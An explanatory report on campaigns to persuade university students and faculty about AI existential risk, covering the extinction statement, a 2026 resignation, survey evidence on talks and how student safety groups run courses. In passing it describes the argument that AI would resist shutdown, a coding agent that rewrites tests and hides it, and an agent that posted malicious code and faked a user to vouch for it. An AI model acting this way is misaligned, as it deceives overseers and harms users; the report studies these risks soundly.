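# Outreach to university students and faculty on AI existential risk

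## What do AI safety advocates want from universities?

AI safety advocates want to persuade students and academics that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and to recruit some of them to help prevent it. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge took up the subject in the 2000s and 2010s. Student clubs brought it to many more campuses from about 2022, with help from nonprofit organisations, sympathetic professors and charitable funders.

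AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity, for instance by leaving people alive but with no real say over their future.

### The argument and its terms

AI safety advocates argue, roughly, that the several companies trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, could cause human extinction. Engineers train such a system on large amounts of data and reward it for good results, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what goals the training has produced. On this view, a system with a goal its makers did not intend would have a practical reason to stop them from switching it off or altering the goal, because either would keep it from succeeding. Money, computing power and influence would also help it achieve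 almost any goal. If it were far more capable than the people trying to stop it, they would probably fail, and humanity could die out even if the system had no goal of harming people.

People dispute every step of this argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself. Believers reply that it would have a reason to stay on even without that desire, since it cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off. Other sceptics doubt that AI will become capable enough to threaten everyone, or that it will improve itself too fast for people to correct it. Others expect methods of control to keep up with AI's abilities.

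AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI. The advocates discussed here mostly mean catastrophic harm, while many academics also include problems such as biased hiring software and unreliable medical tools. A professor and a student organiser can therefore agree that AI safety matters but mean different things by it. Alignment is the narrower problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.

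### Awareness and careers

Advocates have two aims at universities. They want more people to understand the argument that AI poses an existential risk, whether or not those people ever do anything about it. They also want more people to work on the problem, as researchers, policy staff, engineers or managers. This second aim is part of what advocates call field-building, which is work to increase the number and skill of people in a field, as distinct from doing its research.

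The two aims can conflict. An open lecture might reach two hundred people without changing anyone's plans, while a reading course for six might lead one of them to spend the next decade on alignment. Organisers who care mostly about careers have another reason to prefer the small course. They think a few researchers account for a very large share of a field's progress, so finding one exceptional student could matter more than informing a whole year group.

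Most student groups pursue both aims. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, a student group at the University of Virginia, tries to raise awareness by describing the risk on its website as an "under-discussed challenge". On the same page, it offers members research opportunities and "clear pathways" to mentors and to careers in technical alignment and AI policy.

Universities suit both purposes because students are still choosing what to do with their lives and can act on a new idea more easily than a 40-year-old engineer with a mortgage and a specialism. Universities also bring large numbers of computing students together in one place, where a club can reach them by email or with a free lunch.

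Professors matter for different reasons. They train the next researchers, who may go on to train others. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning (the branch of computing in which systems learn from data), helped train David Krueger at the University of Montreal. Krueger is now a professor there and has founded a nonprofit that calls for an indefinite international moratorium on AI development. Professors also review papers for journals and conferences, so they help decide whether a doctoral student can build a career on alignment. Governments ask them for advice too. In September 2026, Bengio spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face when they warned the UN Security Council about AI's security risks (Campus Technology, *AI Leaders Warn of Security Risks at United Nations Briefing*, 2026).

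Few academics go as far as Krueger, and advocates do not need them to. An academic ally is a faculty member who helps the effort by teaching, supervising, sharing expertise, providing rooms or supporting it publicly, whether or not they research AI safety. For example, a law professor who books a seminar room for a student group and speaks at its first meeting is an academic ally.

Advocates use six main routes into a university:

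- Public talks and debates put the argument to a large audience, usually once.
- Student AI safety groups run reading courses, social events and projects through the year.
- One-to-one conversations let an advocate answer a particular researcher's doubts.
- Courses for credit make the subject part of a degree.
- Research grants pay academics and doctoral students to work on safety questions.
- Programmes for other disciplines bring in philosophers, lawyers, economists and others from outside computing.

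### From research centres to student groups

The first academic centres for the subject were small and mostly philosophical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Both centres studied several threats to humanity, including AI. They produced books and papers and gave the topic academic standing, but had no means of reaching undergraduates in large numbers.

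Much of the early technical thinking took place outside universities, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its president, Nate Soares, and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky say that a 2014 paper Soares co-wrote introduced the term "AI alignment problem". In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter asking for research on how to avoid AI's pitfalls. The signatories appealed to researchers but did not specify who would train new ones.

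Student groups took on part of that job. In January 2021 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a reading-group curriculum on alignment called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can.) Students could teach from it without an expert. Groups at nine institutions, including Oxford, MIT, Stanford and Georgia Tech, ran it in a single semester in 2022. Organisers that year could name 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities. More than 80 campuses had groups devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Many of the early AI safety organisers came from that movement. By November 2022 about 30 groups were working on AI safety.

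Organisers wanted to start more AI safety clubs because they thought preventing a catastrophe would take many more able people, and the great majority of students, even those keen on AI, had never heard of the subject. A club with "AI safety" in its name could attract computer science students who would never come to a meeting about effective altruism, a phrase most of them don't associate with computers. An organiser with little free time might need to spend only a couple of hours advertising an online course run by another group.

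Advocates also saw risks in outreach. A clumsy campaign could leave students with a poor impression of AI safety, and talk of how powerful AI might become could make some of them want to build it sooner. One organiser suggested leaving the words "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to look more mainstream. This makes more sense as a way to fill a course whose readings cover existential risk than as a way to raise awareness of it. The evidence for outreach was thin at this stage, consisting of organisers' own reports of a handful of groups' experience over one semester.

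### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang had founded the year before, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Over 100 of the signatories were professors of AI.

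The signatories' names were the useful part for student organisers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard one on reinforcement learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did AI professors at Chinese universities and academics who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. A student who had read about extinction in a club's reading list could now see that an author of a course textbook shared the concern.

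The Center had meant the statement to work this way. In the preamble, summarised in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a short text might make it easier. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, its announcement on the online forum LessWrong, the Center said it hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions a person can hold in public without seeming absurd. The Center's stated mission also includes field-building, along with research and advocacy.

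A doubtful professor can take the signatures as good evidence that eminent people were willing to back the concern in public, but not as a measure of how common the view was among AI researchers, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign. Surveys are a better guide to that. People with very different beliefs could also sign the sentence in good conscience, from someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand to someone who expects it within ten years, and signing committed them to no policy. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, though nobody from Meta's leadership did. Some newspapers suspected the executives of seeking publicity, or regulation that would suit their own firms.

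### Autumn 2026

Three years later, a resignation gave the argument a far larger audience. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure counts the people shown the posts and gives little indication of how many followed the reasoning.

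Stanciuc (2026) recounts Coxon's reasoning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not accuse either company of faking it. He thought researchers inside could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, which is a personal judgement, and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

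The story soon spread beyond technology news. Coxon gave national television interviews, including PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. CNN's *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described a mother who came across the warnings on her phone on the way home from her children's school. Campus Technology, a trade publication for university technology staff, also covered the subject in *AI Giants Warn It May Be Time to Slow Down* (2026).

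Public worry predates September, though. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety was already citing a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Since then, worry has grown among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. This gives organisers who want to keep the subject out of party politics some cause for concern.

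The most useful figures for outreach come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults that appeared three weeks after the resignation. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though a person can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Advocates usually make the extinction argument about the second danger, so many of the people who say they fear for human survival may have something else in mind, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

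This changes the work of a group whose first task was to make the argument known. Few students in the autumn of 2026 will first hear the idea at a club's opening lecture. They are more likely to arrive with a version of it from television, where Coxon told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. Telling them that some experts are worried now adds little. The remaining awareness work is slower, because it involves explaining why anyone expects a machine to resist correction and which objections have force. It is also harder to credit a talk with changing minds when the audience has heard the same claim on the news for weeks.

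Trust may matter more than it did. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and sceptics have long suspected that the companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt". A professor with no stake in those companies is better placed to answer that suspicion than one of their employees. But universities have ties to the companies too. Amelia Zai, a student columnist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used Coxon's resignation to make this point in the Daily Bruin's *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), asking campus laboratories with industry partners to weigh the harms of their work. She quoted the president of the campus AI safety group, who thought the main obstacle was the incentives of companies and countries,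 and William Chang, a doctoral student who founded the university's machine learning group and doubts that superintelligence is near.

The case for steering students toward AI safety careers is, if anything, stronger than before. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence suggests that the field needs more people, and more students read it than any club could have reached by itself. No published figures yet show whether more of them joined student groups that autumn. The timing was unlucky for some students, such as those at the University of Virginia, where applications for the introductory courses had closed on 6 September, two days before Coxon posted.

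## Does a campus talk change what people believe?

A talk can raise people's estimates of AI existential risk immediately afterward. It is unknown whether they still hold the higher estimate a month later, because nobody seems to have followed up with attendees. In the best-measured example, a Harvard event in March 2026, about a third of the people who answered a survey both before and after gave a higher estimate afterward.

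### The Harvard talk

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at the Harvard Science Center on 11 March 2026, six months before Jacob Coxon's resignation put the subject on national television. Harvard, in *Harvard Science Book Talk*, advertised the talk under the full title of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Soares talked for 13 minutes, then spoke with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

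Nate Soares opened his talk with an analogy, according to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. He said that if scientists announced they were breeding extremely intelligent razor crabs to run factories and weapons, people might laugh at first, but they should worry well before the crabs won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as language models already had. His point was that engineers grow these models by training them, and do not design or understand what goes on inside.

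Soares used birth control to explain how training can go wrong. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because it led to children, but people can now satisfy that desire without having children. Likewise, an AI system trained to win users' approval may get it without doing what they wanted. His example was a coding agent that changes the tests instead of fixing the program, apologises when someone objects, and sometimes does it again but hides it better. Asked about research into how AI systems reach their answers, he said it was moving too slowly to keep up. He wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligence but was happy to keep chatbots, self-driving cars and AI for medical research.

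Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same three questions before and after the event. They asked how likely it was that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severely disempower humanity if its development continued unimpeded, how confident people were in that estimate, and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, returning 129 surveys before the event and 113 after. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after surveys of 89 people, roughly half the audience.

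| 89 matched respondents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The median estimate (the middle one when all are put in order) rose by 20 points, but the mean rose by only 6.4. The mean is the better guide to how much people moved, because people tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers. If many estimates are at 50% and the next big cluster is at 70%, a few people raising theirs can move the median the full 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same estimate before and after the talk, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. The 35 who changed their answer moved up by a net average of about 16 points, which is a real change of mind.

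These estimates also assume that development continues unimpeded, so someone who expects governments to step in could put the risk at 90% and still think humanity will probably be fine. Soares calls himself an optimist for much the same reason, pointing out that his book's title starts with "If".

People who were new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had little familiarity with it, nine (60%) raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. These groups are very small. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the experts already knew the arguments, but newcomers may also have been readier to defer to the speaker, or to abandon a first answer that was little more than a guess.

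### How strong is the evidence?

Kestin and Soares reported the strength of their results partly as likelihood ratios, which compare how well two explanations predict the same data.

Nine newcomers changed their estimates, and all nine raised them. If the event had no tendency to push people in either direction, the chance of this would be the same as that of nine heads in a row, (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. If everyone who changes their estimate raises it, the chance is 1. The result is therefore 512 times as likely on the second explanation as on the first.

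The calculation for the whole audience is a little longer because six people went down. The best-fitting explanation gives each person who changes a 29-in-35 chance of going up, and the ratio is

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The 54 people who gave the same estimate twice drop out of it.

Both figures are somewhat generous, because they compare a 50% chance of going up with whichever chance best fits the results. A stricter method gives equal weight to every possible chance, from 0 to 100%. This lowers 512 to about 51 and 3,734 to about 588, so the rise still doesn't look like luck.

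The 512-to-1 ratio accounts only for luck, but bias could also have produced the result. The ratio would be the same if the nine newcomers had raised their estimates purely out of politeness to Soares. A bigger audience would not fix this, because a thousand people doing the same would give an even larger ratio.

People may well have raised their estimates out of politeness. They answered the same questions twice in just over an hour, and could easily guess which way the speaker hoped their answers would move. The speaker then helped write up the results. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29), and took this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. But someone who wanted to please the speaker would probably have raised both answers too.

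The survey also had no control group of similar people who answered it twice without hearing the talk, so there is no way to know how many would have changed their answer just from being asked again or from thinking about the subject on their own for an hour. The matched results leave out about half the audience, including anyone who disliked the talk and left early, since they could not have filled in the second survey.

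Still, asking the same question twice is better than asking people whether they have changed their minds. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then reported that their concern had increased. Respondents can say that without having changed their minds. At Harvard, they would have had to remember their first answer and give a different one to report a change that hadn't happened.

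### Who came to the talk

Only 4 of the 89 people were undergraduates, and 8 were faculty or academic researchers. Although the event was on a campus, most of its audience came from outside the university, as one might expect of an evening book talk that a bookshop and a library helped to organise. Such an audience suits an advocate who wants more people to understand the argument, but someone hoping to find future alignment researchers would do better to advertise through the computer science department.

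Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so the rise to 96% came from two or three people. Kestin and Soares compared their audience with two earlier groups that had both answered a question based on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement.

One was a national sample of 1,001 American voters, whom the polling company YouGov surveyed online in July 2023. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), reports that 70% agreed with the statement, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. AIPI is a think tank that commissioned the poll for its own launch. It favours slowing AI down and says openly that it wants to shape public opinion as well as measure it. The margin of error accounts for random variation in who was sampled but excludes any effect of the choice or order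 of questions.

The other was a group of Harvard undergraduates in April 2024, and only about 40% of them agreed. For *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) emailed all undergraduates, received 326 replies and kept the 273 from students who passed a reading check. Two of the four researchers belonged to the AI Safety Student Team, a campus group with an interest in the answer. Computer science students were overrepresented, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree, so the figure would probably have been below 40% in a sample with fewer computer science students.

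A student can also agree with the sentence without thinking much about extinction. Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students an open question about their biggest concerns. Of the 134 answers, 44 were about job losses and nine were about extinction.

The gap between 93% and 40% doesn't isolate the effect of knowing more about the subject, because the surveys also differed in who answered and when. The people at the talk had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while the students had answered an email for a chance at a $10 gift card. The surveys were also two years apart, and AI progressed in that time. A club that expects a lecture hall of ordinary undergraduates to react like Soares's audience will probably be disappointed, though it would also have many more people left to persuade.

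A larger student survey gives a different impression. In September 2024, Ovi, Fierro and Smith surveyed 862 students at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university, for *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025). They asked for each student's "P(doom)", which they defined as the probability that AI will have catastrophic consequences for human society. The mean was 46.7%, not far below the 50.5% that Soares's audience gave before his talk. However, a catastrophe for society can fall well short of extinction, and some students who write 50% may mean that they don't know. The estimates also formed two clusters, one low and one high, so a speaker at Mines would be addressing two audiences, and the average would be a poor measure of the talk's effect on either.

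No comparable student survey seems to have appeared since Coxon's resignation. At Harvard, views changed most among people who knew little about the subject, and there are probably fewer such people on any campus now.

### Experiments with general audiences

Some online experiments avoid the weaknesses of the Harvard survey, though none tested a live talk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest, three experiments in 2024 that randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to groups. One group saw five news headlines, each with a short summary, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

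The extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing such a catastrophe. Compared with the control group, their ratings were 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

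The quarter-point change after people saw five headlines is about 6% of the range of a five-point scale. The mean at Harvard also rose by about 6% of the full scale after an hour with Soares. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, and Soares's audience had less room to move because so many of them already agreed with him. Still, the similar results are a little discouraging for anyone who organises lectures. In ten small online surveys of 50 people each, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose by a similar amount, from 13.5% to 20.3%, after participants saw a single article or video.

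Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested a complaint many academics make, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They found no consistent evidence for it. Every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, worried more about the immediate harms than about extinction. An organiser can reasonably cite this to a professor working on algorithmic bias who suspects that a talk on AI existential risk will draw attention away from it. The experiments measured only the public's concern, so they do not settle the professor's other worry, about where grants and jobs go.

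People may become more worried about AI in general without accepting the specific argument that it could escape human control. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and compared their answers before and after. Participants came to think worse of AI's effect on society and became less confident that testing could make it safe. The evidence for both changes was very strong. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to Soares's argument. Participants responded to different statements about control before and after the reading, which may have obscured a small effect. This part of the study also had no control group, a weakness it shares with the Harvard survey.

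Telling people that the danger is close may not help much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the late one. The experiment was about jobs, and extinction might be different, but the result is a reason for speakers to be cautious about relying on a frightening date.

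A concrete example may make warnings about AI more persuasive. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups that heard such warnings. In the first round, participants treated the dangers as conjecture. Between the rounds, details emerged of a serious incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Engagious added it to the script. Most participants in the second round had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious credits the story with a sizeable persuasive effect. However, it had also removed references to Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic from the script, which may explain part of the effect.

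Some advocates think speakers should avoid mentioning extinction altogether. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, so most will dismiss a message as stark as the title of Soares's book. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

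This is decent evidence about what to put on a petition but weaker evidence about a talk, because choosing the most compelling of four short messages is very different from listening to an argument for an hour. At Harvard, 15 people who knew little about the subject heard the starkest available version of the argument, and none lowered their estimate of the risk. But they had chosen to come, and the people Trippenbach and colleagues worry about would not have attended.

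### The Hinton Lectures

The Hinton Lectures, a much more prominent event, covered similar ground in November 2026. Geoffrey Hinton hosts this annual public series in Toronto. Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures* describes the 2025 series as the second, which makes this one the third. Hinton is a University of Toronto professor, but this was not a campus event either. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, the organisers sold separate tickets for each of three evenings at a theatre in downtown Toronto and also streamed the lectures. Their partners included the insurer Manulife and the telecoms company TELUS, and an executive from each was on the second night's panel.

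The lecturer, Paul Christiano, helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", by which he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports one of his reasons. Christiano argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, which would let AI speed up its own development.

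Christiano also told a story about a real incident. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, and the agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a fake user to vouch for the code. If the consultancy's focus groups are any guide, having a real case by November should have made Christiano more persuasive, since Soares had to use imaginary crabs as his example in March.

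The lectures by Hinton and Christiano seem to have affected at least one listener. The journalist Paul Wells had been reading about AI's risks "distractedly", like everyone else, and wrote that the two speakers made it all "feel more real and urgent" (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*). He already knew the claim but seems to have taken it more seriously afterwards, a change that a question about probabilities could miss. He is only one person, however, and a columnist has more reason to write about a talk that moved him. The organisers have not published an attendance figure or a survey of the audience, so the best-known talks of the year add almost nothing to the evidence on persuasion.

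### How to test for a lasting effect

An organiser with a popular speaker could test whether a talk changes beliefs fairly cheaply by allocating tickets by lottery. Everyone who applies first fills in a short survey. The lottery should make winners and losers alike on average, including in how interested they already were. Someone with no stake in the result then surveys both groups again after a week, three months and a year. If the winners still give higher estimates of AI risk than the losers after a year, the talk probably caused the difference.

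The losers must not watch a recording before the last survey, which is hard to guarantee when the organisers put one online. The organisers could promise them seats at a repeat of the talk after that survey. The comparison should also include winners who didn't attend, since dropping them would mean comparing only the keenest winners with all of the losers.

The difficulty is numbers. Suppose estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess but a plausible one when people disagree this much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.4 points, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

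2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 6.4² ≈ 345 people.

Adjusting for each person's first answer would reduce the number needed to about 175 per group, if the first and last answers had a correlation of 0.7. Each group would still need almost as many people as Soares's whole audience, and more to make up for those who ignore the follow-up emails. If half the lottery winners didn't attend, the average difference would halve and the test would need four times as many people. Several universities could run the same lottery for the same speaker and pool their results.

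The survey should ask for more than a probability estimate. It could ask attendees to explain in a sentence or two why some people expect an AI system to resist correction, and then to give the best objection they know. Their answers would help separate people who understood the argument from those who had only adopted the speaker's estimate. The organisers could also record who later joined a reading course or applied for a research programme, since a student can raise an estimate from 50% to 70% without changing what they do.

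## How does a student AI safety group work?

A student AI safety group teaches students about AI risk in a short reading course, then helps the most interested ones move into research training or a job. Most people leave along the way. In 2025-26, the AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech received about 360 applications for its courses and accepted about 170. By its own count, more than 15 members moved into a paid fellowship or job in AI safety that year.

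Students have run the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative since 2022, with a few faculty advisers. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues give figures for most stages of a member's path and are frank about what failed. They call that year an outlier, so other groups should probably expect fewer placements.

### First contact

A Georgia Tech student might first hear of the group at a club fair, at a talk or in a department's email newsletter. Email seems to work best. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that in 2024-25 the group got the best return on its effort from mailing lists for particular degrees and majors, followed by screens around campus and word of mouth. Lucy and Josh, in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, also found newsletters best at the University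 of British Columbia. Club fairs there brought in about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising students.

The Georgia Tech organisers most wanted to recruit first-years and graduate students. First-years often haven't settled on a career, and one who stays can help run the group for several years. Graduate students already have research skills and may only need to change their research topic, which matters to organisers who expect very powerful AI soon. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) recommends prioritising them for this reason. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety have often done some of the field's best work.

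Organisers also disagree about how alarming their publicity should be. In 2024, organisers from 13 university groups pooled their opinions, and about 15 people voted on a list of claims, a few of them casting half votes. They voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risks, but 8 to 3.5 against the claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, including being gloomy. Because that claim combined truthfulness with gloom, they may have been objecting only to the gloom. Still, a student who later learns that the organisers privately expect a disaster could reasonably feel misled.

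Talks give newcomers an easy way to approach an organiser with a question. Georgia Tech's group held five in the autumn and three in the spring, when the median audience was about 45 in the room and 10 online. Some speakers explained their own technical papers, which audiences found hard to follow, and the organisers now want more talks on why AI safety matters. All the organisers in the 2024 vote thought good talks improved a group's standing on campus, but they split 6 to 4 on whether talks were a good way to recruit for a course at the start of term. A former leader of Oxford's group is more doubtful in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, writing that talks took a lot of effort to organise and that most of the keenest members would have come to the socials without them.

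A group can also lose members through small organisational mistakes. The Georgia Tech organisers think a student considering giving up a conventional, prestigious career will expect the group to look just as professional. That student may lose interest over a typo, a broken QR code or food that never arrives.

### Getting a place

Georgia Tech's group runs a technical course and a policy course each term. The numbers for 2025-26 were:

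| Course | Applied | Accepted | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 28 | 30 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 5 | 17 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 50 | 18 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 11 | 10 |

AISI's *AI Safety Fellowship Application* asks applicants what degree they are taking and whether they have significant experience in topics such as statistics, linear algebra and data structures. In the autumn, 27% of undergraduate applicants to the technical course got a place, compared with 53% of master's applicants.

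The organisers in the 2024 vote were 9 to 2 in favour of accepting fewer than half of applicants. They also liked application forms that take at least 15 minutes, because people who give up on the form would probably drop out of the course too. They voted 9 to 3 against choosing talent over motivation, which would mean turning away an eager student who had never studied machine learning.

Georgia Tech's experience gives reason to doubt that organisers can select very precisely. Its technical course accepted 39% of applicants in the autumn and 77% in the spring, mainly because fewer people applied, so many students rejected in the autumn would probably have got in a few months later. The organisers say they missed several great applicants for lack of room, and they advise other groups to run more courses if enough promising people apply. Comparing dropout rates between the two terms would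 have been a useful test of selectivity, but the organisers give only one rate for each subject.

### The introductory fellowship

The course is called an introductory fellowship, though it is unpaid. It usually lasts six to eight weeks, and students meet weekly in small cohorts with a facilitator. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* lists a fairly typical syllabus for spring 2026. It starts with the basics of machine learning, which appears to be optional material. Students then read about how quickly AI is improving, and then about two ways training can go wrong. Engineers might reward the wrong behaviour (a failure of outer alignment), or reward the right behaviour and still get a system with some other goal (a failure of inner alignment). The course then covers technical safety methods and AI policy.

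Many groups have students do the reading during the meeting. At MIT, about ten fellows meet with two facilitators over dinner and have no homework, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*. The Harvard group's cohorts meet for two hours, also with a meal, as AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* describes. (AISST is the AI Safety Student Team, the current name of Harvard's group.)

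Students with coursework often skip optional reading or skim it on the way to the meeting. If everyone spends an hour reading the same paper at the meeting, nobody has to pretend to have read it and the facilitator doesn't need to summarise it for half the room. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) reports that this greatly improved both comprehension and discussion. The Harvard and MIT organisers had worried that longer meetings would tire people out, but switching between reading and talking seemed to keep them alert. The organisers in the 2024 vote supported reading during meetings by 9 to 2, and recommended printing the readings so that students could write on them and wouldn't drift to other tabs.

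Free dinner makes a two-hour evening meeting much easier to attend, since students have to eat anyway, and gives them time to get to know each other. Organisers at several universities say food keeps people in the course, though none seems to have tested this by providing it to only some cohorts.

Georgia Tech's group assigned reading to do before sessions, and many fellows stopped doing it or stopped coming. By the end, technical cohorts had shrunk to about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts to about 85%. If those rates held for everyone the group accepted, about 100 of the 169 were still attending. The organisers are considering lengthening the sessions and moving the reading back into them. They also plan to start technical cohorts with 10 to 12 people so that five or six remain, which they think is the best size for a discussion.

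They also want to run more of the course in person, because engagement seems easier to maintain that way. The policy cohorts kept far more of their members than the technical cohorts, even though about 63% of policy fellows were online, compared with 38% of technical fellows. Meeting in person may help, but it doesn't explain that difference. Tougher selection in the autumn, when only 23% of policy applicants got in, may be part of the reason.

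People still drop out of groups that do the reading during the session. The Harvard and MIT groups enrolled about 130 people in autumn 2022 and had about 60 left near the end of term, with much heavier losses at MIT. The organisers suspected that MIT's later start and lack of an office were partly to blame, and that fewer students there had joined with friends.

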